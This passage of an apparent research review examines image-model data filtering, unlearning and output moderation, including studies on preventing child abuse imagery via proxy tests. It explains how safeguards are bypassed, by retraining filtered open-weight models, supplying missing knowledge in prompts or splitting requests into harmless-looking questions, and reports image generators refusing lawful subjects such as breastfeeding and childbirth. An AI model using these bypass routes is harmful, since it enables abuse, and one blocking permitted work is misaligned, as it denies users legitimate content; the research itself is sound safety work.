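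For version 2.1, the company raised the threshold to 0.98, so the filter discarded only pictures that the classifier rated almost certainly unsafe. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, training of the higher-resolution model continued from version 2.0 for 55,000 steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at the new one. Only about 8 percent of its roughly 1.9 million training steps used the looser filter.

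Creative Bloq collected some of the complaints about version 2.0. One user wrote that the filter "got triggered by every other classical painting". Others argued that users should decide whether to make explicit pictures, or that a model can't draw well what it wasn't trained on. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that users could still fine-tune the model on explicit pictures. According to The Decoder, he added that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model containing both explicit content and images of children.

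Users could also no longer imitate particular artists and found celebrities harder to generate. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque attributed this to changes in how the model encodes text, not to filtering. Version 2.0 did have a new text encoder, so a drop in nudity from version 1 could also come partly from the encoder.

### How much nudity remained

Several groups found that the filtered models generated less nudity than version 1, but none found that it had disappeared. When Gandikota and colleagues compared version 2.0 with their own erasure method, they found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reported 197 detections of explicit content for version 2.1, 48 percent fewer than the 376 for version 1.4.

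The filter did about as well against direct requests. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) prompted each model for 1,000 photographs of a naked person. The detector NudeNet found exposed female breasts 1,389 times in version 1.4's pictures and 685 times in version 2.1's.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) reports a much smaller effect, measured with a classifier that also flags other disturbing content. For sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures fell only from 35 percent with version 1.4 to 29 percent with version 2.0. Across all the prompts, the share was 39 percent with version 1.4 and 40 percent with version 2.0, but these prompts also cover violence, hate and self-harm, and a filter for sexual content can't be expected to reduce violence.

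In the largest comparison, *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) generated ten pictures for each of 1,334 prompts, most of them sexual. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 20.9 percent of the pictures from version 1.5 and 14.4 percent from version 2.1. (The figure was 11.3 percent for the later Stable Diffusion XL, but Stability AI hasn't said how it filtered that model's data.) Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual pictures for crude requests but still drew nude women for some prompts about art. This seems to conflict with the complaint about classical paintings, but a filter can discard many harmless paintings and still miss many nudes.

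### Combining things seen apart

Mostaque's reply to his critics relies on image models' ability to combine things that appear only separately in their training data. A model trained on pictures of dogs and pictures of bronze statues can draw a bronze dog. Similarly, a model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even if its training data contained none. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, lists this as one of two ways models acquire the ability. The other is training on illegal material, which developers should remove in any case.

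Thorn therefore advises developers to separate child-related content from adult sexual material in their image, video and audio training data. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, announced child-safety principles. Thorn (2024) lists nine companies that committed to them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI.

To avoid training an image model on both nudity and children, a developer can filter out either the nudity or the images of children. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers filtered out adult content and kept the images of children, but a good deal of nudity got through the filter.

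### A lawful test of filtering out children

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this second option in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They chose to filter out children because "child" has a clearer definition than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted anyone under 18 as a child, including people in paintings and people only partly in view. A more drastic option would be to remove all images of people, but few users would want the resulting model. The developers of GLIDE, an earlier image model, removed these images and afterwards could not get it to draw people at all.

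Nobody can lawfully test a model by having it produce CSAM, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. The glasses stand in for the sexual content because a model has to combine either one with a child, and either can affect how recognisable the child is. They removed pictures of children from two datasets, trained models with Stable Diffusion's architecture on the filtered and unfiltered versions, and had people judge whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

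The first difficulty was filtering out the pictures of children. Researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children, using the pictures, the captions or both. The best found 93.9 percent of the pictures with children in one test set, but also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without any. Commercial datasets are so large that even a detector with a low miss rate leaves many pictures of children in the training data. If 7 percent of two billion pictures show a child, a detector that misses 6 percent of those leaves in more than eight million.

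The two datasets in the experiment were much smaller, with 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures. The filter left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the first and 519,000 in the second. It removed about 27 percent of each dataset, although children appeared in only about 7 percent of the first and 12 percent of the second, so most of the pictures it removed did not show children.

### How many attempts a filtered model takes

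Creţu and colleagues measure protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The reported figure is the smallest number of attempts, $n$, for which the chance of at least one success reaches 95 percent. If half of all attempts succeed, $n$ is 5. A reliable defence would make $n$ so large that finding a successful attempt would take years.

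The filtered models needed between seven and 12 attempts, depending on the dataset and the wording of the prompts. Where 12 were needed, a little under a quarter of single attempts succeed. Filtering clearly had an effect, because raters were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. But having to make a dozen attempts would not stop a determined person. Models trained on the larger dataset needed fewer attempts, which suggests that filtering would protect even less at commercial scale.

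Filtering also made the children look older. Raters put their average age at about 15 when the models had trained on filtered data, and at seven or eight otherwise. Filtering therefore did more to prevent pictures of young children than of teenagers. United States law counts sexual images of anyone under 18 as CSAM, so the protection is partial by that standard too.

Training the filtered models a little further removed most of the effect. One model then needed the same number of attempts as its unfiltered counterpart and the other needed one more, although the children still looked about three years older. Filtering also did not significantly affect whether someone could adapt a model to depict a specific child.

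### A perfect filter

A better detector would presumably help against prompting but might not against retraining. To see what a perfect filter could achieve, Creţu and colleagues chose a concept that was certain to be missing from the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concept was Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained.

The researchers couldn't get the model to draw Sprigatito by prompting, even with detailed descriptions. After some further training on pictures of it, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. To check that the model wasn't relying on the word "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, they repeated the training with the letters of the name scrambled and got 85.

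The retraining here taught the model something new, whereas relearning after erasure mostly recovers what the model had learned before, but this difference hardly matters for preventing misuse. Filtering worked much less well here than in O'Brien and colleagues' language models, where it remained effective through retraining on some 300 million tokens of biology. One likely reason is that a model can learn what a thing looks like from fairly few pictures, especially if it has already learned similar things, whereas dangerous biology is a large body of facts.

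The researchers conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones. The conclusion about open-weight models is accurate only for people who retrain them. Someone who downloads a model and only writes prompts faces the same small obstacle as a user of a closed model.

Glasses are an imperfect substitute for CSAM, as Creţu and colleagues acknowledge. CSAM is more complex and might be harder or easier for a model to produce. They also tested filtering on its own, while a company with a closed model can also check prompts and images and suspend accounts. Their results are strong evidence against relying on filtering alone, but they don't show how much filtering adds to those other measures.

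### What else the models lost

The filter is meant to make a model worse at drawing children, even for lawful purposes such as illustrating a schoolbook. It also affected how the models drew people and places that often appear with children. Creţu and colleagues asked the models for a woman, a mother and a playground, 50 times each. Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older. The one trained on the larger dataset, which contained only pictures with faces, had trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most faces in pictures of playgrounds belong to children. This model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings than as photographs.

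A standard measure of image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these problems. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of them and caused others. With it, the model trained on the smaller dataset became worse at generating playgrounds, which the original filter had not affected. A larger dataset would contain more empty playgrounds, which would probably help, but adding data doesn't correct the imbalance if a filter removes images of young mothers more often than images of older ones.

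### Keeping the forbidden part detachable

Discarding a whole picture because of one thing in it is wasteful, since a model could still learn about light, materials and composition from the rest. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep such pictures in the training data and try to confine the forbidden content to a part of the network that the developer later removes. The method resembles the removable modules that Roland and colleagues built for language models, but adds a step that splits up the prompt.

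Take a picture with the caption "A dark assault rifle resting on sand." A language model divides this into "An assault rifle" and "A dark object resting on sand." The first prompt goes to an "unsafe" branch of each attention layer and the second to a "shared" branch, each with its own weights. (A third branch handles the identity of permitted objects, such as a fox.) During training on the rifle, each layer adds both results to its running description of the picture, $x$:

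$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Training pushes the unsafe branch most strongly to learn what rifles look like, because only its prompt mentions them. The shared branch learns about dark objects and sand. After training, the developer detaches the unsafe branch.

In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and included thick strokes only among the unsafe digits. With the unsafe branch removed, the model could draw a thick 4, which was not in its training data, but it could not draw a 9. The researchers want to keep this ability to combine separately learned things for permitted pictures, though the same ability worries child-safety groups.

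They then trained models on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. They treated 131 classes of dogs and related animals as permitted and the other 869 classes as forbidden. The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested object, and the FID for permitted pictures (lower is better).

| Model | Permitted objects recognised | Forbidden objects recognised | FID |
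|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 82% | 67% | 7.92 |
| Trained on permitted pictures only | 80% | 2% | 10.72 |
| Trained on everything, then Unified Concept Editing | 79% | 7% | 12.43 |
| Pristine | 81% | 0% | 8.35 |

The Pristine model suppresses the forbidden classes as well as a filtered model, which is trained only on permitted pictures, and its image quality is close to that of the unfiltered model. When prompts described a forbidden object without naming it, a classifier recognised the object in 2.8 percent of pictures from both the Pristine and filtered models.

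The separation was less clean on CC12M, a larger and more varied collection of captioned web pictures. The researchers restricted about 38 percent of the data, in 11 categories that included weapons, copyrighted characters and children. The last two columns give scores from two tests of how well pictures match permitted prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | Restricted content produced on request | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
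|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Trained on permitted pictures only | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

Pristine recovers 61 percent of the quality lost to filtering on the first test but only 29 percent on the second. However, it produces restricted content more than twice as often as the filtered model.

### Whether Pristine Models meet the objections

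The design best addresses the complaint about collateral loss. The shared branch could still learn about swings and slides from a photograph of children on a playground, though Sundara Rajan and colleagues report only general scores, without separate results for playgrounds or mothers. The design does not help with lawful pictures of children, because the developer detaches everything the unsafe branch has learned about children.

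The improvement is modest against repeated prompting. If every attempt succeeded at the average rate in the table, Creţu and colleagues' formula would put the number of attempts needed at four for the unfiltered model, 22 for the Pristine model and 50 for the filtered one. These figures are rough because the rates are averages over 11 categories, and children may be easier or harder to suppress than the other categories. They still suggest that a developer who cares most about preventing one kind of picture should prefer a filter.

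Pristine Models also depend on a program that recognises restricted pictures. Any picture it misses trains the parts of the network that the developer keeps. Shilov and colleagues found that their masked language models tolerated many such mistakes. Pristine Models might too, but the main experiments don't test this by varying the error rate.

Those experiments also test the model against prompts but not against retraining, which was the most serious objection. I see little reason to expect a better result against retraining, because a Pristine model without its unsafe branch is at best like a model that was never trained on the forbidden content, as Stable Diffusion was never trained on Sprigatito.

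## When harmful output can be built from permitted knowledge

A model that never trained on some forbidden material can still produce it, because a user can describe the missing part in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this "ununlearning" and argues that it limits every unlearning method, including a perfect one. The paper covers unlearning used to control what a model can do, such as help with bioweapons, but not unlearning used for privacy.

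### The argument from the prompt

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer wants the model not to produce a certain kind of output, whatever a user types.
2. Unlearning can at best give the developer a model that never trained on the forbidden material.
3. A capable model can pick up a new idea from its prompt and combine it with what it already knows, an ability that researchers call in-context learning.
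4. The model still has most of what it needs to build the forbidden output, because permitted subjects rely on the same knowledge.
5. Therefore a user who supplies the missing idea can get the forbidden output even after perfect unlearning, and the developer still needs to filter prompts and replies.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model knows six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer forbids tigers and completely removes their definition. The model still knows what a cat is, and it still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can now write that a "glorp" is a big, striped cat and ask whether a glorp has a tail, and the model can work out that it does. To prevent this by unlearning alone, the developer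 would also have to remove something like "striped", which would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

In symbols, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden questions. The claim is that some prompt exists for which

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

so that the unlearned model answers the forbidden questions about as well as the original did.

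Shumailov and colleagues don't expect filters to solve the problem completely either. Whether a question is dangerous can depend on what the user asked before, and a user can split a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless. Refusals can also reveal information, because when a model refuses to explain one particular recipe, the user can infer that the recipe is worth looking for.

### What the user has to supply

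The glorp example works because the missing idea fits in one sentence and the user already knows it. The argument is much weaker when the user would have to supply a lot of information or doesn't know what to supply.

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested whether language models could reinvent 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, after being made to unlearn them. The researchers gave three models problems that called for the algorithms. Without hints, the models recovered 11 of the 20 between them, all from the 12 whose problems the researchers had rated at levels 2 and 3, presumably the easier ones. Some of these recoveries may be memory rather than reinvention, since the unlearning may have been incomplete.

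Explicit hints helped a good deal. With them, unlearned versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, recovered Hierholzer's algorithm (which finds a route that uses every connection in a network exactly once) in 18.8 percent of attempts, and a method for reversing a step in data compression in 37.5 percent. The original model's rates were 0.0 and 0.8 percent. So a model can use an idea from the prompt, as the third premise requires, but it often can't find the idea by itself.

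An algorithm is also easy to put into a prompt, because a paragraph is usually enough to describe one and the description is in any textbook. Some dangerous knowledge takes much more text to convey. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on filtered data, and these models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. A prompt of a million tokens would hold only a three-hundredth of that. The comparison is rough, because a user with a specific question needs only the relevant papers. The same models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, though someone has to pick out the right abstract first.

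Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it as a skill and can't fully write it down. One example is knowing how a cell culture looks shortly before it fails. A user can't type this into a prompt, which limits the argument. But a model that learns from text would have had trouble picking up the skill in the first place, so there may be little for a developer to unlearn.

Scarcity is probably the most important of these limits. A novice who is missing one step of a procedure often doesn't know which step it is, or even that it exists. A model trained on thousands of papers could identify the missing step, but not after successful unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues accept a narrower form of this point, noting that a model can't solve every task perfectly from a description.

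A search tool weakens the protection that unlearning provides. Their definition of a model's knowledge includes anything it can retrieve, and a model that can search the web may find the missing paper without the user's help. Unlearning then protects only to the extent that the material is hard to find or the unlearned model can't tell what to search for.

### Whether perfect unlearning is the best case

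The second premise depends on the unlearning method. Shumailov and colleagues reason that if users can get around perfect unlearning, imperfect methods must be worse. This holds for methods that leave some of the knowledge behind, but not for a method like RMU, which scrambles a model's activations whenever it processes hazardous text, including text in the user's prompt. A model that had never trained on virology would process a pasted virology paper without difficulty, whereas RMU might impair a model's ability to process the same paper.

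There is some evidence for this. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods can impair a model's use of forgotten knowledge even when the prompt supplies it, and describes this as a side effect that researchers had largely overlooked. It is a defect for someone who wants to remove outdated facts and then give the model correct documents to work from, but close to the whole purpose for someone who wants to keep a model from helping with weapons. Circuit breaking, which works similarly to unlearning, had this effect on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

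This gives less protection than it might seem to, because further training undoes both methods fairly easily. But it means that "as if the model had never seen the data" is the wrong ideal for controlling output. The best model for that purpose would have to fail even when someone explained the forbidden subject to it, so it would also be unable to help a student who pastes in a chapter of a virology textbook.

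### Harmless pieces and dangerous wholes

Ununlearning requires help from a user, but Barez and colleagues also worry about cases in which the model needs no such help. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has unlearned how to exploit a security flaw might work it out again from basic programming knowledge. One that has unlearned a way of making a dangerous chemical might find another, perhaps one that is harder to detect. Barez and colleagues report no experiment in which either happened, but the algorithm study shows the same thing on a small scale with harmless material.

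Dangerous combinations of facts are hard for a developer to find partly because there are so many combinations to check. Suppose a list contains 1,000 facts, each harmless by itself. To find out whether any two are dangerous together, the developer would have to check 499,500 pairs. There are about 166 million combinations of three. An expert could skip most of these because they are obviously irrelevant, but could also miss a dangerous combination.

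Removing more of the permitted knowledge makes harmful combinations less likely, but it also removes knowledge that people use every day. For example, an employee might ask a model to check the program behind a hospital's appointments page. The program inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a command to the patient database, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to retrieve other people's records. Introductory web security courses cover this flaw, which is called SQL injection. The remedy is to send the visitor's text to the database separately, marked as data.

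Suppose the developer has made the model unlearn how such attacks work but has kept the rules of safe programming. The model can still state the remedy. But if the program contains 40 database commands and the employee asks which are dangerous, the model has to work out where a visitor's text could end up and what it could do there, as an attacker would. It would struggle to do this, or to tell whether strange entries in last month's log mean that somebody has already used the flaw. If the employee then asks it to write a new page, it may introduce the same flaw again. Barez and colleagues call gaps like this last one blind spots, and point out that a model may need some of the dangerous knowledge to behave safely.

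The example is invented, but the loss is real enough, since RMU made models much worse at ordinary exam questions about computer security.

The employee could also paste an explanation of SQL injection into the prompt, as the attacker does. But an attacker usually knows which attack they want to use, while the employee asked because they didn't know what was wrong. In this case, ununlearning restores more capability to the attacker than to the defender.

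### Testing harmful and harmless uses together

Most tests of unlearning detect this kind of damage poorly, because they measure what a model has lost on one set of questions and what it has kept on an unrelated set. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) instead pairs each harmful use of a concept with a harmless use of it. One pair consists of a request for a script that steals users' data and a question about protecting such data on a network. Another consists of a request for fake news and a question about how to recognise it.

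The benchmark has 2,583 such pairs covering 68 concepts. Cybersecurity is the most frequent, with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) with 219 and disinformation with 103. The harmful half comes from an existing collection of prompts and GPT-3.5's unsafe replies to them. GPT-5 labelled the concept in each prompt and wrote the harmless counterpart, and two graduate students checked samples of its work. Kale and Harris left out subjects they considered malicious in themselves, such as bioterrorism.

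They first fine-tuned four models on both halves, so that the models learned to give the harmful replies as well as the harmless ones. They then used four methods to make the models unlearn the harmful half: gradient ascent, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probabilities of the unwanted words. Finally, a newer model, GPT-5.4, scored the replies from 0 to 1, judging how harmful they were for the harmful requests and how helpful they were for the harmless ones. The main result is the difference between the two averages:

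$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness} - \text{harmfulness}$$

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, the last two rows show a model trained only on the harmless half and a model trained on the harmless half plus refusals of all the harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
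| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

RMU did best of the four methods, with half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful replies. It preserved harmless uses of the concepts fairly well, with helpfulness falling only from 0.59 to 0.52. More of the harmful behaviour remained than one might expect, at 0.21 compared with 0.05. Gradient ascent removed nearly all of the harmful behaviour, but also most of the helpfulness.

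RMU worked better on larger Qwen models, with separation rising from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion. SimNPO's separation was 0.41 at both 7 and 32 billion. Unlearning does not explain all of RMU's rise, because the original models' separation also increased with size, from 0.22 to 0.38.

The choice of model affected which concepts could be separated cleanly more than the choice of method did. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that handles a concept well in one model will do so in another.

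Some weaknesses of the test could make the methods look better than they are. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful replies and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a method might separate them by style. The test requests also came from the replies used in training. Other choices could make the methods look worse. Kale and Harris did not tune the settings for each method, and RMU is particularly sensitive to them. The automatic judge is only a moderately good substitute for a person. Its agreement with the two students was 0.44 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.72 after its instructions were revised.

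A model can also score well without having had any knowledge removed. The model trained only on the harmless half had been through Llama's original training, and nobody had removed what it knew about hacking or fraud. It scored well because it behaved differently when a request was harmful, as the original model already did. The refusal-trained model outscored every unlearning method for a similar reason, and Kale and Harris warn that its result does not show whether the capability is gone. ConceptGuard therefore scores good suppression at least as highly as removal. That may be unavoidable when harmful and harmless uses draw on the same knowledge, because a model that keeps the harmless uses has to keep most of what the harmful ones need.

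### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue in a 2025 NeurIPS position paper that much confusion about unlearning comes from treating two goals as one. The first is to remove the influence of particular training data, either by retraining without it or by using a shortcut with a provably similar result. The second is to prevent certain outputs, either by training the finished model to avoid them or by putting filters around it.

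Removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's output are separate goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. If a law requires a company to remove someone's records from a model, hiding them with a filter doesn't comply. Conversely, a developer can remove every record containing a particular phone number, and the model may still produce that number because it has learned the format of phone numbers. The same applies to more sensitive information. If a model was trained on the medical histories of many people like a particular woman, a user who enters her age and address may get a correct guess about her health, even if the training data included nothing about her.

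The two goals can conflict, since a company may have to keep information to suppress it. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves that others were spreading without consent, so that it could recognise the pictures and take them down.

Which goal matters depends on the purpose, and privacy law doesn't always require the first. In a 2019 case about the right to be forgotten, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. For weapons, the second goal is clearly the important one.

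Even full control over a model's outputs would not control what people do with them. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source and asks the model to explain a step. This reverses the tiger example, because the user supplies the forbidden part and the model adds something permitted. The explanation might concern a single ordinary chemical reaction. No list of forbidden knowledge would include that reaction, and if a filter checked only the user's question, nothing in it would justify blocking it.

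### Three kinds of forgetting and who needs them

*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) examines the same confusion from the perspective of people who ask for something to be forgotten. It distinguishes three senses of "unlearning". In the strongest, the model never learned the information, or its developer has retrained it so that it might as well never have. In a weaker sense, which is what most unlearning methods offer, the model learned the information and has lost it imperfectly. In the weakest, the model still has the information but doesn't reveal it.

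Many artists wanted Stability AI to erase their work in the strongest sense. They objected to its use without consent, and promises about the model's outputs don't address that. Aslam and colleagues stress that the company retrained Stable Diffusion from scratch to get rid of sexual images, while its founder confirmed that it had left the artists' works in the training data. Retraining was expensive but evidently possible, so keeping those works looks more like a decision about priorities than a result of cost. Aslam and colleagues are too generous in treating version 2.0 as exact unlearning, given how much nudity the filter missed, but the point about priorities doesn't depend on that.

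To illustrate the second sense, they invent a man called Dorian, who was once falsely accused of fraud in online posts. The posts are gone from the web, but a language model repeats the accusations whenever a user mentions his name. Dorian wants the accusations removed from the model without affecting its other information about him, such as his gardening. An approximate method is designed to do this, but it may leave traces that a determined person can recover, and Dorian has no good way to check whether any remain.

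Their example of the third sense is GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that sometimes reproduced other people's published code almost word for word. GitHub added a filter for exact matches without retraining the model. This is enough to address some complaints, but for others, Aslam and colleagues compare it to a state that records where all its citizens go and promises never to look. Even if the promise is reliable, citizens can object to the state having the records.

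They recommend that developers state which sense they are aiming at and justify any choice weaker than the first. That is sensible for personal data and artists' work, but less so for hazardous knowledge, where the people with most at stake are the potential victims of an attack. Those people have no reason to object to a model that knows how a pathogen spreads but never helps anyone spread it, so the third sense would be enough for them if it were reliable. It can be reliable in a closed model with good filters, but protecting them from misuse of an open-weight model requires one of the stronger senses.

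### One layer among several

The usual reply to these objections is that unlearning was never meant to work alone, and the critics largely agree. Barez and colleagues describe it as one component of a broader safety framework, and Bogen and colleagues describe it as one tool alongside others such as filters, licences and acceptable-use rules. They suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, rather than punish it heavily because some output still got through.

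Layering defenses can increase the number of attempts a user needs to get harmful output. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful request in ten, and the model behind it gives a useful answer to one in ten of those. If the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. By the formula that Creţu and colleagues used for image models, a user would need 299 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 29 against either layer alone. A company that runs its own model has a fair chance of noticing a user who makes that many attempts.

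The failures are probably related, however. A request made up of harmless-looking questions is more likely to pass the filter, and it also draws on the ordinary knowledge that unlearning leaves in place. The layers are therefore weakest against the same user, one who understands the subject well enough to break a harmful request into such questions. Layers can also interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues warn that several safety measures together may degrade a model more than each does separately, and that a model that has lost knowledge of a subject may be worse at recognising danger in it. The evidence on this last point is mixed, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one.

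The value of the extra effort depends on whom it stops. A former US executive order, which Bogen and colleagues quote, was concerned with models that make weapons substantially easier for "non-experts" to produce. By that standard, ununlearning is a less damaging objection than it seems, because a model that needs the user to supply the missing knowledge helps only people who already have that knowledge or can find it. Almost anyone can supply it for tigers, but a long laboratory procedure may have steps that a novice wouldn't know to ask about. In that case, the requirement could exclude most of the people a developer is worried about, though not a trained biologist.

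The layer hinders a different group of people, including the hospital employee with the faulty appointments page. A company can switch off a filter for users it has vetted, but a change to the weights affects everyone who uses that copy of the model. Whether the layer is worthwhile therefore depends on how much a novice would have to supply before the unlearned model became useful to them, which a multiple-choice score doesn't measure. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* comes closer by using hints to show how a model's success changes with the amount of help in the prompt.

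## The ban on nudity and whose standards it follows

People disagree about whether models should generate nudity, but researchers use it as the standard test case for concept erasure and usually list it as "unsafe" next to violence and hate. A life drawing and a faked nude of a classmate can show the same body parts, but only the second clearly harms somebody.

In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023), Hao, Kumar and colleagues at Google wrote that "deciding what content to filter is a normative governance decision". A normative decision is one about what ought to be allowed, so measuring a model more carefully can't settle it.

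### Safety and fairness as separate measurements

Hao and colleagues measure the safety of an image generator by the share of its pictures that contain nothing harmful:

$$\text{safe rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{harmful pictures}}{\text{all pictures}}$$

If 50 pictures in 1,000 are harmful, the safe rate is 0.95, but someone must first decide which pictures count as harmful. Nudity counts in erasure research depend on the same kind of decision. NudeNet, for example, can flag a picture of a breastfeeding mother as well as pornography.

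A generator that refused to draw women might have an excellent safe rate for sexual content, but it would be unfair. One of the fairness tests that Hao and colleagues propose compares how often a filter blocks pictures of different groups when the prompt mentions none of them. Another measures whether the results become more sexual when a single detail of the prompt changes, such as "male" to "female". They also define "metric equity", which measures whether a system works equally well for different groups.

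The researchers tested these measures on 40,904 pictures generated from 10,226 prompts, about half of which they had designed to provoke harmful output. A classifier scored each picture for sexual content, and a simulated filter blocked the highest-scoring 5 percent.

| Prompts | Feminine-looking people blocked | Masculine-looking people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No gender mentioned | 4.8% | 3.1% |
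| Gender mentioned | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Matched pairs, such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The same filter therefore appears stricter toward women, neutral, or stricter toward men, depending on the test. Hao and colleagues describe the last two results as parity within a one-point margin, though the gap for matched pairs is 1.2 points. They give no margins of error. The first comparison also can't show whether the filter treats similar pictures differently or the model draws women in more revealing clothes.

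The filter's cutoff was low, at about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had removed sexual pictures from the training data as far as they could, so even the most suspicious 5 percent of the model's output included many pictures that were probably harmless. In a system like this, a fairness gap largely reflects whose harmless pictures the filter blocks. Hao and colleagues recommend choosing filters that limit such gaps as well as explicit content.

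### What five image generators refused to draw

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) found refusals by commercial image generators that are hard to explain as protection from harm. The researchers wrote 161 prompts about people and subjects that carry a social stigma, and tried each one on three Stability AI models (Stable Image Ultra, Stable Image Core and Stable Diffusion 3), on Midjourney, and on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Image Creator. About 24 percent of the 805 attempts were moderated in some way. Usually the system rejected the prompt, but the researchers also counted blurred pictures and cases where DALL-E 3 returned fewer pictures than usual.

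| Subject of the prompt | Systems that blocked it |
|---|---|
| Anything described as "nude" | All five |
| An online sex worker | All five |
| A breastfeeding baby | All except Midjourney |
| A person with anorexia | All except Midjourney |
| A pole dancer | All except Midjourney |
| A person giving birth | All except DALL-E 3, which drew it incorrectly |
| A person with severe acne | Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3 |
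| An obese person | Stable Image Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3 |
| A mafia boss | None |

All five systems rejected a request for a new version of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and another for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. But Stability AI's models and Midjourney produced some nudity when asked for versions of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* or Michelangelo's *David*, whose titles don't contain the word "nude". Riccio and colleagues infer that the systems were matching keywords without regard to context. DALL-E 3 was the strictest, moderating 83 percent of the prompts about artistic nudity in some way.

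Of the ten prompts about reproduction and women's health, only those about menopause and gender transition were accepted by every provider. No provider's published rules listed childbirth or breastfeeding as forbidden subjects, although OpenAI's restricted health content in general. Google's image search returned thousands of results for each of the 161 prompts, and its users can turn off the filter for explicit pictures.

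Riccio and colleagues suggest that the refusals reflect American values, in particular a Puritan tradition of sexual modesty. Although Stability AI is based in London, the audit includes no systems from a country with very different norms, so it can't test this explanation. The 24 percent figure doesn't show how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the researchers chose sensitive subjects. They also did not repeat the prompts to see how much the results varied by chance.

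Some refusals may have better reasons than prudishness. Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that a generated picture of "a person with anorexia" could reinforce a stereotype about what such people look like. But a developer who gave the same reason for refusing a picture of breastfeeding would have to explain how that picture could reinforce a stereotype.

### Thirteen artists and two models

Counting refusals in an audit doesn't show what they prevent people from doing. To study this, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (*Un-Straightening Generative AI*, 2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 for five weeks and discussed the results with them in weekly workshops. The group included poets, painters, textile artists and a performance artist.

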